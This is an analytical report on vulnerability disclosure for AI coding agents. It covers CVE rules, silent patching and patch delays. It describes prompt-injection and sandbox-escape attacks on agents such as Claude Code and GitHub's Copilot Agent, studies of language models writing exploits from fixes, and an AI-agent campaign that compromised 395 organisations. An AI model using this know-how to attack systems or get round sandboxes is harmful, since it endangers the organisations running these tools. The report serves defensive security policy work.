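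The library argument does not support Anthropic's position on the second sandbox flaw, because the rules allow a single ID for shared code and this flaw got none. The rules also make no exception for flaws that the vendor finds itself. Anthropic replied that anyone could view the commit. If the commit made the flaw public, the rules recommended an ID; otherwise, Anthropic had not told the public about the flaw.

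Even so, Anthropic didn't break a CVE rule. SecurityWeek reports Guan's complaint that Anthropic had not assigned an ID, but Anthropic had no authority to assign one in spring 2026. It could have asked GitHub, which had assigned the ID that OSV lists for the February flaw in Claude Code itself. After Guan published his findings, he or anyone else could also have requested an ID, and a Root would have had to review a refusal. Anyone can still request one, and the August 2026 rules would now apply. Those rules can't alter existing IDs and records, but this flaw has no ID or record.

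The CVE Program has been testing a remedy for the naming problem. In its Supplier Authorized Data Publisher pilot, a vendor can state in an existing CVE record how a flaw in a component affects the vendor's products. CVE Board minutes show that the team planned to start with three to five vendors, all of them CNAs. Siemens, which had pushed for the scheme, says it was introduced in April 2026, though the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) still described it as a pilot in May.

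With such a statement, Anthropic could list the Claude Code versions that contained the first sandbox flaw. It would have been ineligible to issue one in 2025 because it wasn't a CNA. A simpler option is to ask GitHub to add Claude Code to the existing record, since the rules recommend that CNAs update records when they get important new information.

### The Copilot audit log

Microsoft was already a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) when it fixed a gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log in August 2025. It told Zack Korman, who had reported the gap, that it would not assign a CVE ID because customers had nothing to install.

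Cloud companies had long followed this practice. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency*, a blog post from June 2024, describes it and announces a partial change. Microsoft would assign CVE IDs to critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act. The post quotes rule 4.2.2.2, then new, and stresses the word "or" between its two conditions. Lisa Olson, who wrote the post, sits on the CVE Board.

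Microsoft's policy is narrower than the rule it quotes, which also covers flaws below critical severity if people outside the company need to assess the risk. The log gap meets that condition because customers who had relied on the log in an investigation needed to know that entries might be missing. If Microsoft rated the flaw below critical, its refusal followed its own policy but still went against the CVE Program's recommendation. The reason it gave Korman doesn't justify the refusal either, because customers can have a risk to assess even when they have nothing to install.

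The gap seems to count as a vulnerability, although Microsoft could have argued that it didn't because it gave nobody access to a file they couldn't already open. Companies keep audit logs to enforce their rules on who may read what, and the definition of a vulnerability includes behaviour that lets someone violate such a policy. The CNA rules also favour assigning an ID when a CNA can't reach a clear decision. Once Korman had published his account, he could have asked a Root to decide.

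A Copilot flaw can get a CVE record even though Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. The "exclusively-hosted-service" tag exists for such records, and Microsoft lets customers filter out flaws that require no action from them. In August 2026, Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-24301 to a different Copilot flaw, which it had also repaired on its own servers, according to *Policy Pulse*. That flaw could have exposed data, although Varonis, the security company that found it, saw no evidence of exploitation.

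Other people have been confused about hosted products. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, a contributor signing as Art wrote that it would have been better to keep two withdrawn 2025 CVE IDs for hosted software and add the tag. For a time, only the provider of a cloud service could assign or request an ID for it, but the current rules don't have this restriction.

### A weakness reduced by retraining

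Vendors have their strongest case for not requesting a CVE ID when the flaw is in a model's behaviour. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it had retrained the model behind its Atlas browser agent to resist a new class of prompt injection. If OpenAI had not announced this, the CVE rules would probably not have called for a record, but being an AI product would not have been enough to exempt Atlas.

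The better reason is rule 4.1.6, under which a way around an inherently imperfect defence should not normally count as a vulnerability. Training a model to resist hostile instructions is such a defence. The rule makes an exception for defences that are fundamentally ineffective, but this training doesn't seem to be one of them, since even the weakest model in Gray Swan's competition resisted more than nine in ten attempts. A critic might still invoke the exception because attackers can try repeatedly.

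The rules' wording in December 2025 was less favourable to vendors. It covered only ways around detection, with an exception for a product that claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. The August 2026 revision added techniques that make a flaw harder to exploit, and retraining fits that description better.

A record for such a flaw would also be hard to write. CNAs consider whether flaws can be fixed independently when deciding if they are separate vulnerabilities, but retraining can make many attacks less likely to succeed at once. The record could list the old model snapshot as affected, but listing the new one as "fixed" would mislead customers if attacks on it sometimes still worked. After an incomplete fix, a CNA may assign a new ID to the remaining weakness or keep using the old one. With either choice, customers would still need other information, such as attack success rates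 from before and after the change, to judge how much safer the new model is.

The CVE Program's AI working group has drafted a playbook to clarify when flaws in AI products, including prompt injection, should get CVE IDs, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The group said that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. In October 2025 the Board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The August 2026 rules contain no provision specific to prompt injection, so CNAs have to apply the general ones.

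The case against a public record is weaker when the fix includes changes outside the model. Gemini CLI failed to enforce the user's list of permitted commands. Attackers could exploit this through prompt injection, but the flaw was in ordinary code, and Google's advisory later received a CVE ID. OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards around Atlas. If any of those changes fixed a similar flaw, that flaw could have qualified for a CVE ID, even though the model's susceptibility to prompt injection did not.

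GitHub's Copilot Agent is harder to classify. Guan bypassed a scan for access keys, and rule 4.1.6 describes this sort of imperfect detection. He also bypassed restrictions on the agent's network connections. A specific mistake in how GitHub implemented those restrictions would count as a vulnerability. GitHub called the problem an architectural limitation, but the rules don't exempt such limitations.

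Under the August 2026 rules, CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if its effect on security is surprising or poorly documented, but they may decide otherwise if the default is consistently well documented and widely known. Anthropic arguably strengthened its case for not requesting a CVE ID when it warned users that Claude Code Security Review was not hardened against prompt injection. A vendor could therefore reduce the pressure to publish a record by documenting a weakness instead of repairing it.

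### AI companies as numbering authorities

In April 2026, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that July. Its scope includes open-source projects, as Callahan notes, so it should cover the sandbox library as well as Claude Code.

Anthropic can now assign an ID for a flaw in Claude Code without going through GitHub, which has benefits and drawbacks for outsiders. Anthropic must publish its policy on assigning IDs and keep its vulnerability notices readable without a login. But it now decides first whether a flaw in its own product is a vulnerability and which products to list in the record. Because of NIST's cutback, customers will often see only the severity score that Anthropic chose.

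The vulnerability figures that Anthropic has published since July mainly concern other people's software. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, and 629 had been fixed. It counted 733 advisories, including both CVE IDs and GitHub's own identifiers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review, attributed 442 CVE records to Anthropic's work. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others.

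These commitments do little for Claude Code's users. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers flaws the company finds in open-source software and, with authorisation, in closed-source software. Taken literally, this includes the sandbox library, but the policy's rules on reporting to maintainers seem written for other people's projects. A similar deadline for Anthropic's own products would be useful. Guan published his account of the second sandbox flaw 50 days after Anthropic released the fix, which is longer than either new limit.

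The number of records Anthropic has published about its own products since it became a CNA is less clear. Radical Notion's *Anthropic Vulnerabilities*, an undated third-party tally, lists 39 records, one of them in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. AKAOMA's list had 27 in May 2026. The higher figure may reflect new disclosures or a different way of counting, and neither total separates the IDs Anthropic assigned from those GitHub assigned.

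The CVE Program has also designed a six-month pilot, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, for AI companies whose models find flaws in other organisations' products. Participants must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and notify the vendor before going public. Any public disclosure that meets the program's criteria should get a CVE ID regardless of severity, which is broader than Microsoft's policy for its cloud services.

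The pilot could lead to a public record when one AI company finds a flaw in another's product. If the vendor isn't a CNA, the finder can assign an ID and publish a record after 72 hours, unless another CNA has already done so. If the vendor is a CNA, as Anthropic now is, the finder must leave the assignment to the vendor. The pilot won't reveal flaws that a company finds and silently fixes in its own agent.

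## What attackers learn from a released fix

The usual argument for silent patching is that describing a fix helps attackers exploit installations that haven't been updated. Many customers do update late. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports Moody's finding that the median time to patch is 87 days, even for flaws that attackers already exploit. A published description could therefore be useful to attackers for weeks.

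Writing for Rapid7 in 2022, Tod Beardsley argued that skilled attackers can infer a flaw by comparing the software before and after the update, a practice known as patch diffing. He had never seen an IT administrator do this to decide whether an update was urgent.

Beardsley concedes that silent patching shuts out casual attackers, who can use an exploit but can't write one. He thinks the harm outweighs this benefit, because silence also shuts out the people who test a company's defences and those who build detection tools. The vendor's future engineers may also reintroduce the flaw because nobody told them about it. He believes users and defenders far outnumber casual attackers, but he offers no measurement. The number of casual attackers may also matter less than how much harm each can do, since one with an automated tool can harm many customers.

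An essay from PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, is more favorable to silent patching. The company's founder, Louis Nyffenegger, writes that defenders used to have some time after a patch was published, because attackers had to find the relevant change, understand it and build an attack from it. Linux kernel developers often fixed security flaws in small commits with innocuous messages, and other maintainers buried such fixes among unrelated changes. This worked reasonably well because people have limited patience for reading code. Language models don't have that limit, so Nyffenegger doubts that adding unrelated changes still helps. Giving a false reason for a change, such as routine cleanup, might help. That is probably the best remaining argument for revealing less about installed software, but a false reason would also mislead customers about how urgent the update is.

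### FortiWeb and cohttp

Fortinet's FortiWeb, a web application firewall, had a flaw that let attackers take complete control of the device and was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Researchers at the security firm Defused detected an exploit for it on October 6, 2025. Fortinet released a fix on October 28 but published no advisory or CVE ID until November 14, according to CyberScoop's *Fortinet’s delayed alert on actively exploited defect put defenders at a disadvantage*. The release notes for the corrected version didn't mention the flaw.

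VulnCheck's *Fortinet FortiWeb Exploitation Hits Silently Patched Vulnerability* criticises Fortinet's silence, arguing that attackers study new releases whether or not vendors announce the flaws they fix. Attackers may well do so, but these attacks began about three weeks before the fix, so they can't have originated that way. FortiWeb is better evidence for the other half of Beardsley's argument, that silence leaves defenders uninformed. For 17 days, customers could have installed a fix for a flaw under attack, but Fortinet had given them no reason to hurry.

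Ben Harris, chief executive of the security company watchTowr, told CyberScoop that customers would probably have updated right away if they had known. This is plausible, but nobody measured it. He acknowledged that Fortinet might not have realised how serious the flaw was. Fortinet replied that it balances customer security with "responsible transparency" and said it was contacting affected customers directly. On the day of the advisory, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies seven days to deal with it. CISA could not have listed it sooner because the flaw had no CVE ID.

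The cohttp case gives a better idea of how fast attackers react to a public code change. Cohttp is an open-source OCaml library for building web servers and other web software. In August 2026, Sapphire Livingstone reported a flaw that could let a visitor read files outside the folder a server was meant to share. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, helped write the fix. In a post quoted in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026), he wrote that requests probing for this kind of flaw reached his website about ten minutes after the fix became public. He concluded that automated programs were watching public code repositories.

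This is one observation from one website. Scanners often try this kind of request on public web servers anyway, so the timing could be partly coincidence. Anyone watching may have read the maintainers' explanation as well as the code.

The maintainers disclosed the flaw in *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* and asked users to upgrade as soon as possible. But the timeline in OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the public fix to August 14, and the release followed around August 20. For about six days, attackers could read the fix while users had no corrected release to install. Claude Code's users had a similar four-day gap in March 2026, after Anthropic's public commit. The CVE record for cohttp, which OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) reproduces, appeared on August 29, 15 days after the fix became public.

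Madhavapeddy also tested how little an attacker needs to know. Claude Fable refused the task, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an exploit in under a minute from only a vague description, according to tl;dr sec's *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier concluded that a "mere rumor" of an exploit is enough. The test covered one flaw, and Madhavapeddy already knew the answer, so he could tell when the model had found it.

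If the result holds more widely, it partly supports both sides. Even a cautious advisory could give attackers what they need, but so could a hint in a changelog. PentesterLab describes two cases from July 2026, involving the Fastjson library and WordPress, in which other people built working exploits before the discoverers published their full accounts. In the Fastjson case, the researchers had already said publicly that a flaw existed, so the case shows how much a small signal can reveal, but it doesn't show that attackers would have noticed a fix that nobody mentioned.

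### How much a description adds

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest experimental evidence for withholding descriptions. The researchers gave GPT-4 tools such as a web browser and a terminal, and asked it to exploit 15 publicly known flaws in copies of real software. GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws within five tries when it had their public descriptions, but only one flaw (7%) when it didn't. Nine other models and two vulnerability scanners failed on every flaw.

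Given a description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15. Without the descriptions, it still identified five of the flaws but could exploit only one. The descriptions therefore helped it exploit flaws as well as find them, and withholding them would have stopped this attacker in almost every case.

However, Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without a description of the flaw, but never with the code of a fix. A silent fix to installed software gives attackers that code. It is less convenient than a description because it doesn't explain what an attacker could gain or under what conditions the flaw appears, and the security repair may be one of many changes in an update. But it shows which part of the program the vendor repaired, so the 7% figure probably understates what attackers can do after a silent client-side fix.

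*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could reproduce a flaw from its fix. It used 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all of which researchers had already shown to be exploitable. The agent, running GPT-5.1 Codex Max, had access to the source code and a test machine, but the only information it received about each flaw was the commit that fixed it. It reproduced 56 of the flaws in its first run, and repeated runs raised the total to 64. First-run attempts, including failures, took about 19 minutes and cost about $4 on average. Reproducing a flaw meant making the kernel crash, which falls short of a usable attack.

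Memory of old exploits doesn't seem to explain the result. The agent reproduced 59% of the flaws fixed before the model's training data ended and 52% of those fixed afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Pu and colleagues also sorted the fixes by how much the commit message revealed, which comes close to testing silence directly. The agent reproduced 46% of the flaws when the message didn't acknowledge a problem, 56% when it acknowledged one without giving steps, and 75% when it gave steps. This pattern would be expected if silence helps a little, but the first group had only 13 cases and the last only eight. With 13 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 75%. A weaker setup using GPT-5.1 Codex reproduced 23%, 48% and 75% of the flaws in the same three groups. Explanations may therefore matter most to less capable attackers, as Beardsley's concession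 about casual attackers would suggest.

*PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that produces working demonstrations of known flaws in JavaScript packages. With an older model, GPT-4o-mini, the system succeeded in 58.4% of cases from the fix and in 71.7% when it had a detailed report. With a newer model, Qwen3.7-Plus, the success rate from the fix rose to 85.3%. The average cost was at most about 25 cents per flaw.

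| Test | Model | What the model received about the flaw | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Public description | 87% of 15 |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Neither a description nor a fix | 7% of 15 |
| Tran and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Fix | 58.4% |
| Tran and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Detailed report | 71.7% |
| Tran and colleagues | Qwen3.7-Plus | Fix | 85.3% |
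| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Fix | 56% of 100 |

The studies used different flaws and definitions of success, so only comparisons within a study are safe. For the older model in the JavaScript study, a detailed report added 13 percentage points to the success rate compared with the fix. In the 2024 test, a description added 80 points compared with having nothing. Most of the benefit of a description in the 2024 test may therefore disappear once attackers can read the fix. The JavaScript result is also uncertain because the flaws were already public, so Qwen3.7-Plus may have seen some of them in training, and because at least one commit message named the type of flaw.

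In both 2026 studies, the researchers also gave the model the commit containing the fix, whereas a real attacker has to work out which change is a security fix. *From LLMs to Agents* (2025) compares language models and agents on this task, and cites a 2019 study of "secret" security patches in open-source software. A fix in a small public library, like the one behind Claude Code's sandbox, is presumably easier to spot than one inside a large update to a closed program. The models in both studies could also read the original source code, which attackers usually lack for closed products.

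Developers often publish fixes without publicly explaining them. Tran and colleagues examined 26,803 CVE records that linked to a fix on GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, the fix was public before the record, with a median gap of 18 days and a mean of 147. Customers who found these fixes would often have struggled to use them, since 70% came with no test files to help check whether an installation was vulnerable.

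These gaps don't prove that the vendors meant to hide anything. Willison reports that Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said GitHub used to assign a CVE ID in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks. Craig-Wood publishes new releases with the ID marked as pending. The sample covers only about 7% of all CVE records and leaves out every flaw that never got a CVE record, so it can't show how many fixes stay silent permanently.

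### How quickly attacks follow

Attackers have been getting faster for years. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) compiles estimates from Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant of the typical time between a fix and the first known attack. That time fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 44 in 2020, 32 in 2021–22 and five in 2023. It was minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, so attacks typically began before a fix existed.

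The series covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't give the odds that any particular fix will lead to an attack. Most of the fall had happened by 2023, too early for AI to explain it. Even in the 2024 test, only one of ten models could exploit anything. If an attack starts before the fix, as with FortiWeb, the attacker learned of the flaw some other way. Patching silently won't hide the flaw from that attacker, but an announcement can still give customers a reason to install the fix.

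Newer figures provide some evidence that AI is speeding up attacks. Greig's article *Google* (The Record, 2026) covers *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026). Attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. But monthly disclosures also doubled over those eight months, from 5,045 to more than 10,000, so part of the rise may be because there were more known flaws to exploit. Google's researchers wrote that it is "possible" that attackers use AI to compare product versions and analyse patches and advisories, but they did not report how often this happens.

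In late August 2026, one person directed a few hundred AI agents against a print-management server, using two flaws disclosed four days earlier. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that the first break-in came less than four hours after the agents started work. The campaign compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The case supports the argument for withholding details of flaws, since publishing them carries risks that AI can increase.

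But AI also makes code easier to read. Ezra and Zhang quote CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, who wrote that AI makes it easier to turn "a patch diff or advisory into a working exploit". If attackers can work more easily from either one, a silent fix gives less protection than it once did, and people who update late face more danger whether or not the fix was disclosed. A direct test would compare how soon attackers exploit silently fixed flaws and disclosed flaws of similar severity. None of this research makes that comparison, which would be hard because a silently fixed flaw that nobody attacks usually stays unknown.

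### Fixes on the vendor's own servers

Beardsley's main argument against silent patching depends on attackers having the changed code, which they don't have after a server-side fix. An attacker who was already using the flaw may notice that it has stopped working, but other attackers have little information about it. Silence can therefore keep a flaw's details secret in a hosted agent, but not in an installed one.

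The usual reason for secrecy is much weaker for server-side fixes, because once the fix reaches every user, no late updaters remain for attackers to target. If the fix is complete, even a full description of the old flaw won't help anyone exploit it in that service. In the 2024 test that produced the 7% result, the attacker had neither a description nor a fix, but the software was still vulnerable, so the result doesn't carry over to this case.

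Vendors have a reason to withhold details when a fix is incomplete. Retraining a model or adding a filter may only make an attack less likely to succeed, and a precise account could help attackers find a variation that still works. It could also expose other companies' products. Guan's attack through GitHub worked against agents from three vendors, so a detailed advisory from one of them might have helped attackers target the other two. But secrecy may not protect these products for long, because attackers with AI models may not need a vendor's description to find a flaw. Researchers at the security company Wiz used Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol to help find a serious flaw in the programming language PHP in August 2026, according to a timeline quoted by Willison (2026).

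A vendor can keep the method of attack private and still disclose that the flaw existed. The notice could give the dates of the exposure, the data at risk and any signs that someone had exploited the flaw. Customers have no update to install when the fix is server-side, so the case for disclosure has to be based on this past exposure, as it is for Microsoft 365 Copilot's missing audit entries.

Many agents combine installed and hosted parts, so a vendor may fix one flaw in both places. Attackers can then examine the change to the installed program and may use it to find the weakness on the server. The vendor therefore can't count on the secrecy of a purely server-side fix.

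### Embargoes and early access

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw confidential for a limited time, usually until a fix is ready. Beardsley accepts keeping a flaw confidential for a short time after the fix if the product is hosted, or if it is installed by a small, tightly controlled group of users and nearly all copies update within hours. Claude Code doesn't fit the exception for installed products because anyone can install it and some copies need manual upgrades.

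Waiting a few days to a couple of weeks to announce a flaw in a hosted agent does little harm to patching, but evidence can be lost in the meantime. tl;dr sec notes that GitHub keeps its log of Git events, including the copying of code, for only seven days. Suppose a hijacked agent copied a company's private code from GitHub and the vendor announced the flaw two weeks after fixing it. The relevant log entries would be gone unless the company had already been exporting its logs. A defensible delay should therefore depend on how long customers keep the logs they need and how long the vendor needs to finish the repair.

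Embargoes before a fix are also hard to maintain. Wiz reported the PHP flaws on August 24, 2026, and the plan was to publish the fix and the details together on October 21. Information leaked first, and Ezra and Zhang report that exploit attempts reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix. Immediate publication would hardly have been safer, because the developers needed time to prepare a repair for software that runs on most websites, but a 58-day embargo left a long time for a leak to occur.

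Some open-source maintainers now question whether embargoes are worth the effort. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026) quotes an April 2026 mailing list discussion in which Jeremy Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw that a researcher had found with a language model. If so, keeping the report confidential gains little. The worry is reasonable, but some of these flaws may be harder to find than others, and even a few days of confidentiality can give maintainers time to prepare a fix.

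tl;dr sec reports that Madhavapeddy considered three ways to shorten the dangerous period and found problems with each. Maintainers can prepare a fix in a private copy of a GitHub project, but they can't run their usual automated tests there. They can release fixes continuously, as Google does with Chrome, but Chrome is a single program, whereas a library may be inside a hundred products that its maintainers don't control. Cloud companies can block attacks in their networks, but open-source projects have no equivalent. Makers of coding agents can more easily release fixes continuously, at least for the installed program. They have less control over the libraries inside it and over other companies' products that contain a copy of the agent.

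A vendor can also give the fix to some customers first. Broadcom, which owns the company behind the widely used Spring programming framework, announced such a programme in June 2026. Paying customers get security-only releases through a private repository before other Spring users receive them. Broadcom says it will keep issuing CVE IDs for all supported versions. Writing for SecurityWeek, Beardsley objects that this amounts to selling early access to information about exploits. A spy agency can afford a subscription, and it could study the fixes while the much larger number of non-paying users remained exposed.

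Beardsley's objection to early access is persuasive for software that customers can inspect, although early access protects the customers who pay for it and careful vetting could keep some attackers out. The objection becomes more serious as AI makes fixes easier to analyse. It would apply equally to an AI company that gave business customers a corrected version of an installed agent before releasing it to everyone else. If the company repaired a hosted agent for those customers first, they would be protected without receiving any code to study, but its other users would still be waiting.

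## How long customers keep running flawed versions

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor update themselves by default, so customers who leave the settings alone should usually receive a fix within days. But some customers deliberately stay on an older version, and others don't know that theirs is out of date.

### Why installed agents stay old

One reason customers delay updates is fear that the new version will behave differently. CyberScoop's *AI’s constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* (2026) reports that developers typically wait a week or more before upgrading, because new versions often bring short-term performance and stability problems. Yossi Pik, co-founder of the security company Backslash Security, said some IT teams won't install a version until they have seen it run somewhere else. Claude Code had 16 releases in roughly the first half of June 2026. At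 that pace, a team that tests every version for a week is about seven releases behind.

Other customers pin the software, freezing it at a chosen version until somebody approves a change. Backslash Security's *The Three Feeds of Cursor's Security Fixes* (2026) gives three examples: an image (a ready-made copy of a computer's software) used for automated builds, a container with a fixed set of tools, and a company build that the IT department has locked. Any of these can go months without a version change.

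One public example is Gitpod, which offers developers ready-made coding environments. Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage : npm : @anthropic-ai/claude-code* lists a Gitpod image dated January 16, 2026 that contained Claude Code 1.0.90. A Gitpod image dated August 25, 2025 contained the same version, so that version was at least 144 days old by January 16. Snyk's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code vulnerabilities* shows that Anthropic had reached 1.0.120 by September 19, 2025. An environment built from the January image might update Claude Code after starting, but each new environment would start with the old version. The image has been downloaded about 20 million times over its lifetime, but that total doesn't measure how many people ran this version.

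Companies can also manage installations centrally, and Anthropic lets those that distribute Claude Code through their own channels block updates. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) added settings in version 2.1.163 that stop copies outside an approved range of versions from starting. This was more than two months after it fixed the second sandbox flaw, and copies older than 2.1.163 presumably ignore the new settings. An older setting with a similar name prevents Claude Code from installing a version below the minimum, but it doesn't force anyone to upgrade.

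Some customers run old versions unintentionally. According to Anthropic's setup guide, npm's general update command may not install the newest release of Claude Code because it respects the version range from the original installation. Claude Code also can't update itself if it can't write to its own npm folder, and the user sees a notice only once. On Linux, the guide's package-manager instructions select the slower "stable" channel.

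Products built on Anthropic's development kit add another delay. The kit's Python version uses its own bundled copy of Claude Code by default, according to Anthropic's *claude-agent-sdk 0.2.188* (2026), so a customer could update Claude Code on a computer and still run an old copy inside another application. Customers can't identify these products by name, because the branding rules in Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* forbid calling them "Claude Code".

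The delay depends on how often the product's maker updates the kit. 21st.dev, for example, went from version 0.2.45 of the kit to 0.2.61 in a single update, according to its changelog. Up to 15 releases may have come out in between, though the entry doesn't show whether any of them fixed a security flaw.

Project Zero, Google's team that looks for software flaws, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". Willis (2025) defines it as the period when a supplier has a fix but the companies that ship the final product haven't included it yet. For Claude Code's own sandbox library, the gap was only two days for the first flaw and four for the second. The supply chain is longer for other companies that embed the agent.

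Since July 2025, Project Zero's remedy has been to publish the supplier, product and reporting date within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that the team was still doing so in November 2026. Willis hopes the notices will prompt product makers to ask their suppliers about fixes. He gives no figures for how long the gap lasts, and the notices cover only flaws that Google's researchers report. They wouldn't have helped with the second sandbox flaw if Anthropic found that flaw itself, as the company says it did.

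### Measured delays

The best measurements concern ordinary software. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of Verizon's annual breach report, organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier. Among 13,000 organisations, only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities had been fully remediated, down from 38%.

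Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management software, supplied Verizon with more than a billion records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) tracks each affected installation from the day CISA added its flaw to the catalogue. In 2025, 35% still had the flaw after 28 days, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no near-term prospect of repair.

Abbasi's median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days, and organisations closed more cases than ever, but the number of cases grew by 78% in a year. The median also depends heavily on how repair time is defined. Verizon's 43 days probably includes the wait for the last affected machine in an organisation, while Qualys seems to count each repair separately. Moody's reported a still higher median of 87 days.

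None of these figures measures how long customers take to install a silent fix. CISA's catalogue uses CVE IDs, so it can't include undisclosed flaws. If customers update more slowly when nobody tells them about a flaw, these studies miss the slowest cases.

For agents, the clearest evidence comes from OpenClaw, an agent framework that runs continuously and can execute commands for its user. *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) covers a scan by the security rating company SecurityScorecard, which found 28,663 internet addresses with exposed control panels and flagged 12,812 installations as open to remote takeover. Techzine reports that three serious flaws were fixed on January 29, 2026, eleven days before SiliconANGLE's article, and that most of the installations were still running older versions. HEAL Security, citing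 SecurityScorecard's team, puts that share at 78%.

Eleven days isn't long, and people who leave a control panel open to the internet are probably less careful than most users. Still, all three flaws had public advisories, and those weren't enough to get most of these people to update quickly.

Evidence for coding agents is much weaker. The installer tool mise counts downloads of each version of Claude Code under two names, *claude* and *claude-code*. On June 13, 2026, the most downloaded version under *claude* was 2.1.85, from late March, which predates the fix for the second sandbox flaw. It had 4,562 downloads, more than twice as many as any other version. But the counts for *claude-code*, from two weeks earlier, had no such peak. The top five versions each had between 869 and 928 downloads, and the most popular, 2.1.150, was recent.

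The peak may come from an automated build that had pinned 2.1.85 and kept downloading it. But the counts seem to cover all time, so many of those downloads may date from when the version was new. The counts therefore can't be used to measure how long customers take to update.

An outsider could build a better series by recording npm's download counts for each version every week. The registry shows these counts for the previous seven days (GitHub, 2021), so weekly records would track the decline in downloads of old versions. Downloads still wouldn't equal users. Amplifying, which tracks npm downloads of coding agents, can't observe Claude Code's standard installations. It also saw daily downloads of OpenAI's Codex jump 30- to 50-fold for one week in spring 2026, apparently because of automated traffic.

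Vendors could probably measure much more accurately how long customers keep running flawed versions, because an installed agent has to contact a server to use the model. They could publish the share of active installations older than each corrected version without identifying anyone. They can also get the last customers off flawed versions sooner by retiring those versions, as Anthropic did for the flaw described in GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025).

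### What an advisory changes

Security teams can't treat every update as urgent. Verizon wrote that organisations often can't keep up with the number of flaws they have to patch, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Teams therefore triage these flaws. Each known flaw a scanner finds typically becomes a ticket, which the team ranks by severity, by whether attackers are already using the flaw, and by what the affected system can reach. A high-ranking ticket can justify an update outside the normal schedule.

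When a vendor fixes a flaw silently, this process has nothing to rank, so customers leave the update until the next routine upgrade. In the FortiWeb case, Ben Harris of watchTowr told CyberScoop that many organisations "understandably delayed patching" because they were following their standard change procedures. Those procedures exist because an update can break other systems, but without a warning, customers don't know that waiting is also risky.

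A low severity rating can have nearly the same effect. A team that found the record for the first Claude Code sandbox flaw, rated 1.8 out of 10, would probably have put the fix near the bottom of its queue, even if the team relied on the sandbox to protect credentials. Ratings are a rough guide at best, and CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* suggests they are losing influence to evidence of actual attacks.

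Customers can also keep running a flawed version because the notice lacks a CVE ID. Backslash Security describes two serious flaws that let Cursor's agent escape its sandbox on Macs. Cursor published advisories for both, but neither had a CVE ID, so teams that tracked only CVE IDs got no ticket. Backslash says "nobody upgraded" in those teams. That must be an overstatement, since Cursor updates itself by default, but copies pinned to an old version could have stayed unpatched.

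Version numbers can mislead even a team that reads the advisory. Cursor fixed one of the escapes on July 14, 2026, in version 3.1.2, which belonged to an older release line. The main line had reached 3.11 four days earlier. A simple check would pass 3.11 as safe because its number is higher than 3.1.2, although 3.11 was built before the fix. Backslash advises customers on the main line to ask Cursor which version contains the repair.

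Customers have even less information about the outside tools that an agent uses. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) notes that tool servers using MCP have no vulnerability database and no standard configuration file for a scanner to read. The most common file name appeared in only 30.7% of the projects that keep their list of servers in a file. A team may therefore be unable to tell which tool servers its agents use, let alone whether one has a flaw.

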